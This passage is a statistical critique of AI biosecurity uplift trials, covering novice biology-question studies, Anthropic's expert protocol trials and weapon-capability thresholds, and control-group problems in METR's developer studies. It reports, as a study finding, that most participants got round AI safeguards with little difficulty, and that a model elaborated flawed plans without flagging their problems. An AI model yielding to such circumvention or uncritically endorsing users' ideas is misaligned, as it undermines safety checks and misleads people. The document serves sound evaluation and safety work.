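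A difference that large is plausible while a model gives novices almost no help. If AI raised a novice's chance by 0.001 percentage points, graduates would account for more of the additional attacks once it raised a graduate's chance by a little over 0.1 points. As models become more useful to novices, the much larger number of novices could outweigh the graduates' advantage. The critics therefore have a good case that graduates become dangerous first, but the reply may be right that novices eventually add more risk.

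Non-experts are still the right participants for testing OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, because both concern help to non-experts. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define.

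## Novices answering biology questions with and without AI

AI models made a large difference when novices answered biology questions at a computer, although models of the same generation made little measurable difference in the 2025 laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. The evidence that AI helped is strong. But 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, which overstates the increase in accuracy, and most of the answers came from only ten people.

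### Two cohorts and eight sets of questions

The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, although some had experience of testing or prompting language models. In the control condition they could search the internet but not use AI, not even the AI summaries in search results. In the AI condition they could use several models at once and compare their answers. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through.

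Forty-seven participants had a background in science or engineering and could program. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single long task. The tasks came from ABC-Bench, which has three coding problems with a five-hour limit each, and Long-Form Virology, a chain of design exercises lasting up to 13 hours.

The other ten came mostly from subjects such as English, psychology and film. Over two months they answered questions from the remaining six sets, with 1.5 to 6 hours for each question. They alternated, doing one task with AI and the next without it.

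### The results in percentage points

Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for the figure of 4.16, and say that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after adjustment. If 4.16 were a ratio of accuracies, 5% would have become about 21%. The paper labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the arithmetic fits that label:

odds of a correct answer without AI: 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

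odds with AI: 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.219

accuracy with AI: 0.219 / 1.219 ≈ 18%

Accuracy therefore rose about 3.5-fold, or by 12 to 13 percentage points. With a control accuracy of 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to gains of about 7 and 22 points, though this range ignores the uncertainty in the 5%.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The table shows four of the comparisons.

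| Questions | Control | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" problem | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

Most of these control scores are well above the adjusted 5%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the adjustment, but models of odds often estimate accuracy on a typical question, and a few easy questions can raise the average far above that estimate.

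The Virology Capabilities Test has the highest ratio in the table but the smallest gain of the first three rows, because so few control answers were correct. This is partly due to the scoring, which required participants to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Suppose a list has five statements and a novice judges each one correctly 55% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If AI raises the rate for each statement to 77%, that chance becomes 0.77⁵, or about 27%. An improvement of 1.4 times on each statement would thus appear as a ratio of more than 5. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit, and it favoured AI at every checkpoint, so the strict scoring affects the size of the ratio but not whether AI helped.

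The results for each coding task come from about 15 people. If the "Fragment" problem was scored as pass or fail, the averages would be consistent with seven successes among nine people with AI and one among six without it. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of 0.04, which is modest evidence for a gap of 61 points. Both groups scored zero on another of the three coding problems.

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which AI users did not do better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. That is plausible, but with 15 people the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, so AI might still have helped or hindered considerably. According to Scale AI's summary, the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, but Long-Form Virology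 was the longest task and showed no gap in favour of AI.

### What alternation gains and risks

Alternation, which statisticians call a crossover design, lets researchers compare people with themselves, as Meta did in its cyber trial. For N people, the variance of the estimated effect is

4σ² / N if each person works in one condition

2σ²(1 − r) / N if each person works in both

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and r is the correlation between a person's scores with and without AI. If r is 0.5, the second variance is a quarter of the first, so ten people who alternate give as much precision as 40 people assigned once. Part of this gain comes from extra work, since everyone who alternates produces two scores.

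The main risk is carry-over, in which working in one condition changes how a person performs in the next. Someone who has watched a model break down a virology problem may do better on the next one without it. If this added four points to control scores, a true gain of 20 points would be measured as 16. Drug trials with this design usually leave a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off, but a short gap won't make people forget a useful approach.

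Carry-over could also exaggerate the benefit, because people used to having AI may try less hard without it. Most of the ten received an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop a task if they thought they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. One participant wrote after a control task that the questions "would have been way easier with an LLM". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such expectations could bias the results.

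Frequent switching does deal well with slow changes, such as general practice or the arrival of a better model, because they affect both conditions about equally. If everyone works without the model first and with it second, these changes are mixed with the model's effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which one group wrote an attack plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised its plan without the model, so the model's help can't be separated from the benefit of a second day's work. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared the first-day plans of people with and without the model, who had all had one day to work.

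Zhang and colleagues could have strengthened their design by randomising the condition for each question. Participants could predict whether they would have AI next. They also picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet, although a rule steered them to the set with the fewest completed tasks.

### Many answers from ten people

The paper lists two participants per question for five of the six written sets and one for the sixth. If these numbers cover both conditions together, the ten people gave 394 answers, or about 39 each. Answers from the same person tend to be correlated, because someone careful on one question is usually careful on the others, so the 394 answers provide less information than 394 independent ones would. The formula for RAND's three-person teams applies again, with m now the number of answers per person and ρ the correlation between two answers from the same person. Statisticians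 call its denominator, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. The table uses ten people with 39 answers each.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 134 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 12.4 | 31 |
| 1 | 39 | 10 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person reduces the effective sample to about a fifth of the number of answers. Asking each person more questions helps little. If the paper's numbers apply to each condition separately, each person gave about 78 answers, but at the same correlation the effective sample grows only from 81 to 90.

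This formula applies to an average score, or to a comparison in which each person works in one condition. It overstates the uncertainty when people alternate between conditions, because their general ability largely cancels out when researchers compare them with themselves. Differences in how much each person gains from AI do not cancel. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study of ten people has a margin of error of at least about ±7 points on the average gain. Researchers can get below that only by recruiting more people, however many questions each person answers.

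A suitable model has to allow for all of this. Zhang and colleagues describe one for their analysis of the participants' written notes. In simplified form:

score = average for this question set and condition + person's general level + person's own response to AI + difficulty of the question + noise

The second term works like the skill term in the laboratory trial's pooled model, and the third allows for some people gaining more from AI than others. The researchers dropped the third term when the calculation failed. Dropping it tends to make intervals too narrow if people do differ in how much they gain. The researchers do not describe the model behind the 4.16 estimate, so readers cannot tell whether its interval allows for those differences.

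The conclusion that AI helped would probably hold even if the published interval had wrongly treated every answer as independent. If the true design effect were 4.8, the corrected interval would be √4.8, or about 2.2, times as wide on the logarithmic scale. It would run from about 1.5 to 12, which still excludes 1 but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

The choice of unit also affects the study's best-known finding about safeguards, that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting round them. The published percentages for the AI condition all correspond to whole numbers out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the unit seems to be smaller than a person. The researchers also did not test the safeguards directly. An AI model read participants' notes and found no mention of difficulty in 89.6% of cases. The same process recorded refusals by a language model in 22%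 of the control cases, even though people in the control condition had no model to use, so its labels need checking before they are relied on.

### Experts and AI alone

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 41.3% against 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

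The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Extra time did little for the control participants, whose scores barely changed as they worked, but it might have done more for people who understood the subject. The 5.5-point lead in virology is also smaller than the margin of error in the novices' score, which is roughly 8 to 11 points either way with 60 or 120 answers. Still, the results show that AI brought novices into the experts' range, which the internet alone did not.

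On many question sets, the novices would have scored higher by submitting a model's answer unchanged. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the novices who had access to them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues generally compare the novices with the best model, which a novice could not have identified in advance. On the human pathogen test, where the paper also gives the models' average, that average and the novices' score were both 41%.

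The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But the comparison used only 18 questions, and the researchers stopped collecting answers early because a few participants had found questions from the set online.

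Novices can lose accuracy by rejecting good answers. In about half of the cases in the AI condition, the notes expressed doubt about which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but this is only a correlation, and deferring would be a poor strategy on questions the models get wrong.

For a developer, the gap means that novices could gain more from the same model than the measured uplift, either by learning when to trust it or by using software that passes on its answers directly.

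### What written answers imply for a threshold

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern people's ability to create weapons. Whoever wrote a test question has already done part of that work by noticing the problem, describing it accurately and, in most of these sets, listing the possible answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cautions that higher scores with AI do not show that people have become more capable when the measure is a poor proxy for the ability of interest.

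One reply is that a malicious user doesn't need to become more capable as long as the model stays available. I think this is right about knowledge, because an attacker who copies a correct answer is as dangerous as one who understands it. But the attacker also has to know which answers to copy, and participants with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. A wrong answer that loses one mark on a test could waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

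Zhang and colleagues go beyond their data when they suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, since nobody in the study handled any equipment. It is easier to defend their recommendation that developers either show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards. After this study, developers can no longer argue that novices are unable to get expert-level information from a model, so they would need another reason to conclude that a model is below the threshold. Neither the 12-point gain nor the ratio estimates how many more people would succeed at making a weapon.

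The importance of the written result also depends on who does the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on this study and the laboratory trial, points out that a novice might use AI to design an experiment and then have trained staff or an automated "cloud laboratory" carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and the quality of the written design would matter much more. The commentary calls for a controlled trial of that whole process, with physical results.

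## Trials with PhD biologists on harder tasks

A trial with novices cannot show how much AI would help trained biologists develop a new weapon. From November 2025, Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, described several studies with more expert participants. Most participants were PhD biologists, and the largest control group whose size Anthropic published had 11 people.

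### From known weapons to novel ones

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known biological and chemical weapons, and help to people with basic technical training. Its CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons, and well-resourced teams that could use a model in place of scarce experts. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar upper level, CBRN-4, for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

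Trials with experts became more important because Anthropic had largely decided what to do about known weapons. Since Claude Opus 4, it has protected its strongest models as though they had crossed CB-1, so another novice trial was unlikely to lead to stronger safeguards, but a finding about CB-2 still could.

One of the expert trials asked participants to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic first listed the trial as evidence about CBRN-4, but in April 2026 moved it to known weapons because the task has a published solution. The participants are more skilled than the people CB-1 describes, so the trial is better at ruling danger out than at showing it. If PhD biologists fail with the model's help, people with less training would probably fail too, but they might also fail where the biologists succeed.

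### The protocol trials

The participants had no experience with biological weapons or with defending against them, and they did no laboratory work. Graders used a rubric with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The table shows the results for participants who had access to a model.

| Model | Days allowed | People with the model | Average score | Average critical failures (of 18) |
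|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | not given | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 10 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 10 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 12 | not given in the text | 4.3 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two thresholds that would indicate an important rise in capability: an uplift ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures. It originally reported that the group with Opus 4.5 had an average score of 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's average, and an average of 5.8 critical failures. The model met neither threshold, but it came very close to the first. The ratio implies a control average of about 0.34, so an average of 0.68 would have been enough. The group had ten people, so one person scoring 0.1 higher would have raised the ratio to about 2.

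In February 2026, Anthropic reported the lower average of 0.61 for Opus 4.5 shown in the table, without explaining the change. The revision was about five times as large as the gap between the model's earlier average and the mark. A result this sensitive to grading could not establish whether the uplift ratio was above or below 2.

In April, Anthropic compared six people who had only the internet, ten who had Opus 4.6 and twelve who had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. Each participant had 16 hours. Anthropic also graded five protocols that Mythos Preview had written on its own, using additional tools. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and even the best protocol from each AI group had two critical failures.

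Anthropic's written results do not give the control group's average. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, cites Anthropic's chart for average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the model working alone. If 0.27 is right, the Opus 4.6 group scored about 1.9 times as high as the control group, and the Mythos Preview group needed an average of only 0.54 to reach the old mark of twice the control group's average.

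The five protocols that the model wrote alone averaged 4.0 critical failures and ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by people using it. The typical participant therefore did no better than the model alone, although the comparison is uneven because the model had additional tools.

With six controls and twelve people using Mythos Preview, the smallest difference that the trial could reliably detect was about

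2.8 × √(1/6 + 1/12) = 1.4 standard deviations

The exact figure for groups this small is closer to 1.5. An effect of 1.4 would put the average Mythos Preview user ahead of about 92% of the control group. Six more controls would have lowered the limit to about 1.1.

Anthropic described the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than the control group's. If it used a standard two-sided 5% test, the observed difference was at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is fairly good evidence that the model helped. The evidence that it helped more than Opus 4.6 is weaker, and Anthropic claimed only that Mythos Preview users did better on average. Groups of 12 and 10 can reliably detect differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The gap of 2.3 critical failures is that large only if the standard deviation of individual counts was below about 1.9, and Anthropic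 did not publish that standard deviation.

### Groups that worked at different times

The average of 6.6 critical failures for Opus 4.6 had already appeared in Anthropic's February system card. Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, so the people who used it almost certainly worked after the Opus 4.6 group had finished. The card does not give dates for the six controls. Whichever group they worked alongside, comparing them with the other group means comparing people who worked in different periods.

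Groups from different periods can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. A later round of recruitment may attract stronger biologists, and graders may become stricter or more lenient. Anthropic did not report random assignment, but even random assignment could not have balanced these differences between rounds.

The time allowed also changed. Among the three Opus models, average critical failures fell from 8.4 with two days to 6.6 with three days and 5.6 with four. This pattern fits the number of days better than the order of release, since Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 but its group had one day less and more failures. Both groups had 16 hours of working time, but an extra day leaves more time to notice a mistake between sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that the varying conditions might explain some of the differences in results.

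In November 2025, Anthropic dealt with this problem by comparing each group with the control group from its own trial. On that basis, Opus 4.5's uplift ratio was 1.97 and Opus 4's was 1.82, a much smaller difference than their raw scores suggest. This is the right approach when conditions change, but it adds the random error of two control groups. Suppose researchers compared Mythos Preview's uplift with Opus 4.5's, using groups of 12 and 6 for the first and 10 and 11 for the second. The smallest reliably detectable difference would be

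2.8 × √(1/12 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/11) ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

Comparing the two AI groups directly would lower this to about 1.2, but would require assuming that only the model had changed. Researchers face the same choice in drug trials that add new treatments over several years.

### Measuring against the tools of 2023

Anthropic has good reason to keep measuring uplift against the tools of 2023, because comparing each model only with the one before it could miss a large total increase made up of small steps.

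But today's controls use today's internet, so the uplift that Anthropic wants to know has two parts:

uplift since 2023 = (AI group today − control group today) + (control group today − control group in 2023)

A trial can estimate only the first part. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the researchers blocked AI summaries in search results for the controls. Anthropic did not report whether it did the same.

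The published scores give a rough indication of the second part. Dividing each AI group's original score by its uplift ratio gives control averages of about 0.31 in the trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. The control average in *Section 2* for 2026 is 0.27. The averages don't rise steadily, but the groups were too small and their conditions too different to rule out a steady improvement among people with only the internet.

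Researchers could estimate the missing part by giving some controls an archive of web pages from 2023. This would be inconvenient, and participants could still use what they had learned since then, but it would match Anthropic's stated baseline better than an ordinary internet connection.

### A mark that leaves out the control group

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the mark of 4.5 critical failures with a more demanding one, an average below 1.8. After consulting experts, it thought the new figure better reflected the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex protocol. Anthropic no longer mentioned the uplift ratio of 2, so its comparison of the trial's result with the remaining mark did not use the control group.

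Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old mark but missed the new one by a wide margin. Anthropic had warned in November that it might revise the marks, and did so two months before it published the Mythos Preview trial, so it did not make the change to excuse that result. Opus 4.6, the model it was assessing at the time of the change, missed both the old and new marks.

The change was large. Suppose every participant has the same chance of each critical failure, and the failures are independent. The chance of writing a protocol with none is then

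(1 − average number of failures / 18)¹⁸

| Average critical failures | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.5 (old mark) | 0.6% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (new mark) | 15% |

On these assumptions, a model reached the old mark when about one in 180 PhD biologists could write a workable protocol with its help, and it reaches the new one when about one in seven can. I think one in seven is late for a warning sign, although Anthropic points out that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out. The assumptions are crude. As in the 2025 planning trial, the true chance would be zero if everyone failed the same step. If mistakes are concentrated among weaker participants, the chance could be much higher than the table shows. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many participants made each critical failure, without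 describing the steps.

An absolute mark is useful because the danger depends partly on whether people can complete the task at all, and because six controls are too few to measure a ratio precisely. The finding that Mythos Preview users fell short is fairly secure. The 95% confidence interval around their average would reach 1.8 only if the standard deviation of individual counts were about 4, more than twice what the simple model above predicts.

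But an absolute mark cannot show how much the AI helped. A group of very skilled virologists might reach it with only the internet, while weaker participants might miss it even if the model helped them a lot. Requiring both a difference from the control group and a minimum level of success avoids this problem.

In a separate trial of Opus 4.6, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to write reports on novel biological workflows. Anthropic registered in advance that it would consider the result worrying only if there was a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants fully succeeded. The AI group scored about twice as high as the control group, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so the result did not meet both conditions.

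### Ten scenarios and no reported control group

In the trial of Mythos Preview that addressed CB-2 most directly, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists the model and up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. Several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic reported no control group.

The result would have been notable if graders had judged even one plan both credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results had differed from those of earlier models, but no plan qualified. Graders found technical gaps in even the best submissions, and in some cases the model had developed a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out its problems.

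Counting individual successes makes sense when a single capable team could cause great harm, but ten people are too few to reliably detect rare successes. If one PhD biologist in 20 could write such a plan with the model's help, a trial of ten would have a 60% chance of finding none. Zero successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

Without a control group, graders also had to judge from the plan itself how much the model had contributed. This would have mattered more if a plan had succeeded, because Anthropic would then have needed to know whether the model was responsible.

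### Mythos 5 and a less clear judgment

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The system card reports no new protocol trial with the 18 critical failures.

The scenario trial now used five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic again did not describe a control group.

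A chemistry trial did have a control group, in which three PhD chemists used only the internet while seven others worked with the model. By the usual formula, the smallest difference this trial could reliably detect was about 1.9 standard deviations, but the true limit for groups this small is about 2.2. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" over the controls but gave no scores, so readers cannot tell whether "significant" meant statistically significant or just large.

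Anthropic considered a different exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have CB-2 capabilities. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had removed the specialists' advantage.

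The design cannot support that conclusion because every team had the model. To show that the model closed a gap, researchers would need to measure the gap between specialists and generalists working without it. The ranking could also plausibly be due to chance. If the six teams had finished in random order, the top two would both have been generalists 20% of the time.

Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This estimate is closer to the 2023 baseline than a control group using today's internet is, but it is expert opinion, and nobody ran the comparison.

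Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, mainly because the model was weak at producing new ideas and at strategic judgment. It still thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5 might therefore have crossed CB-2 under the wording that Anthropic replaced in May. Substituting for scarce experts is a higher standard than making existing experts more effective.

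The determination affected public access less than one might expect. Anthropic thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research and pass those requests to a weaker model. Anthropic kept its existing level of security against theft, but acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's full biological capabilities. This gap is important because CB-2 is about well-resourced users.

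### Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and the case for larger studies

Anthropic ran no human trials for Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. It judged that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5, so a new trial was unlikely to change its assessment. Yet Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests. Anthropic gave more weight to a small experiment in which each model had to plan a protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 produced all 30 designs in its single run, while Opus 5 produced 17 in one run and none in another. These three runs are weak evidence that Opus 5 is less capable. Skipping the human trials also meant relying on the uncertain judgment about Mythos 5.

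In September, Anthropic found "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, and kept the additional biological safeguards. Its system card mentions uplift trials among the methods but reports no results from a comparison with a control group. The human evidence came mainly from experts who tested the model and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median rating among biologists was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0.

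Anthropic also repeated the crop-disease exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The reversal shows that ranking five or six teams establishes little. Anthropic interpreted the results more cautiously than in June, saying that generalists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise but specialists keep a modest advantage.

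Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 evidence agreed that the model probably did not cross CB-2, but objected that the conclusion depended heavily on subjective ratings from a few experts, possibly fewer than ten in all. They asked Anthropic to recruit more experts and to let independent assessors examine the unpublished data.

Larger panels would be more likely to include an expert who would give a model the top rating, which Anthropic reserves for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given one of these models that rating. If one suitable expert in five would give it, a panel of three would include no such expert about half the time, compared with 7% of the time for a panel of twelve. But a larger panel would still lack a control group, so it could not measure how much better experts do with the model than without it.

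A better version of the crop-disease exercise would randomly give the model to half the specialist teams and half the generalist teams. If each of the four resulting groups has n teams, the smallest reliably detectable change in the gap between specialists and generalists is about

2.8 × √(4/n) standard deviations

To detect a change of one standard deviation, the study would need about 32 teams in each group, or 128 in all. Anthropic's two exercises had 11 teams between them.

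## How the trials compare: controls, tasks, participants and reporting

The table compares the main trials that had a control group. The intervals for RAND and the Claude 4 models were calculated from the published scores, assuming for Claude that Anthropic's ± figures are the half-widths of 95% intervals.

| Trial | Control and AI groups | Participants | Control condition | Task | Main estimate (95% interval) | Decision it informed |
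|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 25 and 25, in each of two cohorts | PhD biologists; biology students | Internet | Five written research questions | +0.88 points out of 10 for biologists, +0.25 for students | None directly; OpenAI was developing an early warning system |
| Two unnamed chatbots (RAND) | 4 and 8 teams of three | Researchers playing attackers | Internet | Attack plan | −0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 9 (−1.25 to +0.80) | None |
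| Llama 3, cyber (Meta) | 31 novices and 31 experts, each working both ways | Meta staff | Internet | Simulated hacking | +22% phases completed for novices, −6% for experts | Safety assessment for the open release |
| Llama 3, weapons (Meta) | Not published | Pairs with little or moderate training | Internet | Attack plan | "No significant uplift" | Judgment that release carried low risk |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 8 to 10 in each | Outside contractors | Internet | Plan to acquire a weapon | Ratios of 2.53 (1.4 to 4.4) and 1.70 (0.95 to 3.0) | Stronger safeguards for Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4 |
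| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | 76 and 77 | Novices, mostly undergraduates | Internet, AI blocked | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | No single release |
| Los Alamos pilot | 5 and 5 | Staff without laboratory experience | Internet | Three-day experiment with bacteria | 4 successes with AI, 3 without | None |
| Biology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 47 in one condition each, 10 alternating | Novices | Internet, AI search summaries off | Written and coding problems | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | No single release |
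| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 11 and 10 | Mostly PhD biologists | Internet | Virus protocol | Ratio of 1.97 | Assessment against the upper threshold, CBRN-4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 6 and 12 | Mostly PhD biologists | Internet | Virus protocol | 4.3 critical failures with the model | Assessment for known weapons; strong safeguards applied anyway |

The trials Anthropic used in its decisions had about ten people per group, but the 153-person laboratory trial was not tied to any particular release. A developer has to decide within weeks, and a large trial can take more than a year. The trials also report their estimates on too many different scales for anyone to average them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers publish the mean, standard deviation and number of people for each group, which would at least let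 readers convert the scores to a common unit.

### What "internet only" means

Almost every control group had the internet, but search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their links. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on participants' devices and on the network. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, control participants had to search in Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI Overview, so the comparison depended on their following this rule. The researchers' platform logged every use of its own models, but they could not rule out AI use elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that the controls in its Opus 4 trial had "basic internet resources" but did not say whether these included AI summaries. Even if a trial blocked all chatbots and AI summaries, control participants could still read web pages written with AI.

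Control participants may also use a chatbot deliberately. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, in which people in the control group probably cannot obtain the drug. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, and one control in five secretly uses it with full benefit. The control group's rate becomes

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

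The risk difference falls from 10 points to 8, while the uplift ratio falls from 3 to 2.1. Secret AI use by the control group therefore distorts the ratio more, which matters when a company sets its limits as ratios, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. When AI helps, this error always makes the model look safer than it is.

Some of the interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty and researchers then exclude their data. The admissions are useful, but excluding people carries the same risk as excluding those with poor attendance did in the laboratory trial, so the guidelines recommend keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. As a check, researchers can then estimate the effect on people whose use of AI followed their assignment:

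effect = difference between the assigned groups / (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

In the example, this gives 8 / (1 − 0.2) = 10 points, the true effect. The method requires a reliable record of who used AI, and it assumes that group assignment affects the results only through AI use. The correction also widens the interval by the same factor, so it removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost precision.

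Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, which is what one group has during the trial, from the baseline, which is the reference point for judging the result. A fixed baseline reveals increases that build up in small steps, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five successive models makes people 1.3 times as successful as the model before, people using the fifth are 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times as successful as at the original baseline. That exceeds Anthropic's acceptable level of 2.8, even though no comparison between one model and the next would reach it.

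Capability thresholds concern how dangerous AI assistance has become in total, so a baseline of the tools available in a fixed year suits them better than one of today's tools. Comparing against today's tools shows what one more release would add to a world that already has rival models, which a developer may reasonably want to know before withholding a product.

### METR's developer trials

Trials with programmers show how reliance on AI can disrupt a control group. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers chose tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

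The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Without the randomised comparison, anyone relying on the developers' estimates would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, they took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable, and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

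More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. A participant in the first trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so the earlier estimate may have had some of the same bias.

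Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds 20 of the 40 tasks that benefit, the trial measures a saving of 12.5% on the remaining 80. This estimate is correct for the tasks in the trial, because the researchers randomised them after the developer chose them, but too low for the developer's work as a whole.

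Losing tasks after random assignment is worse, because it can bias the estimate even for the tasks in the trial. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when they have no AI, the remaining tasks without AI will be easier, and AI will seem less useful. Time also became hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

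METR is considering several other designs. In one, researchers would set the tasks so that developers couldn't choose easy ones. Another would assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, but METR expects this to discourage even more people from joining and to reduce the study's power. Most of the biology trials already have fixed tasks and assign whole people or teams, so participants can't withhold tasks. Refusal to take part could still be a problem, especially in trials with experts who use AI every day. A trial that recruits only biologists willing to work without AI may miss those who benefit most from it. Shorter sessions and higher pay could reduce this problem, and researchers could report how many people declined and why.

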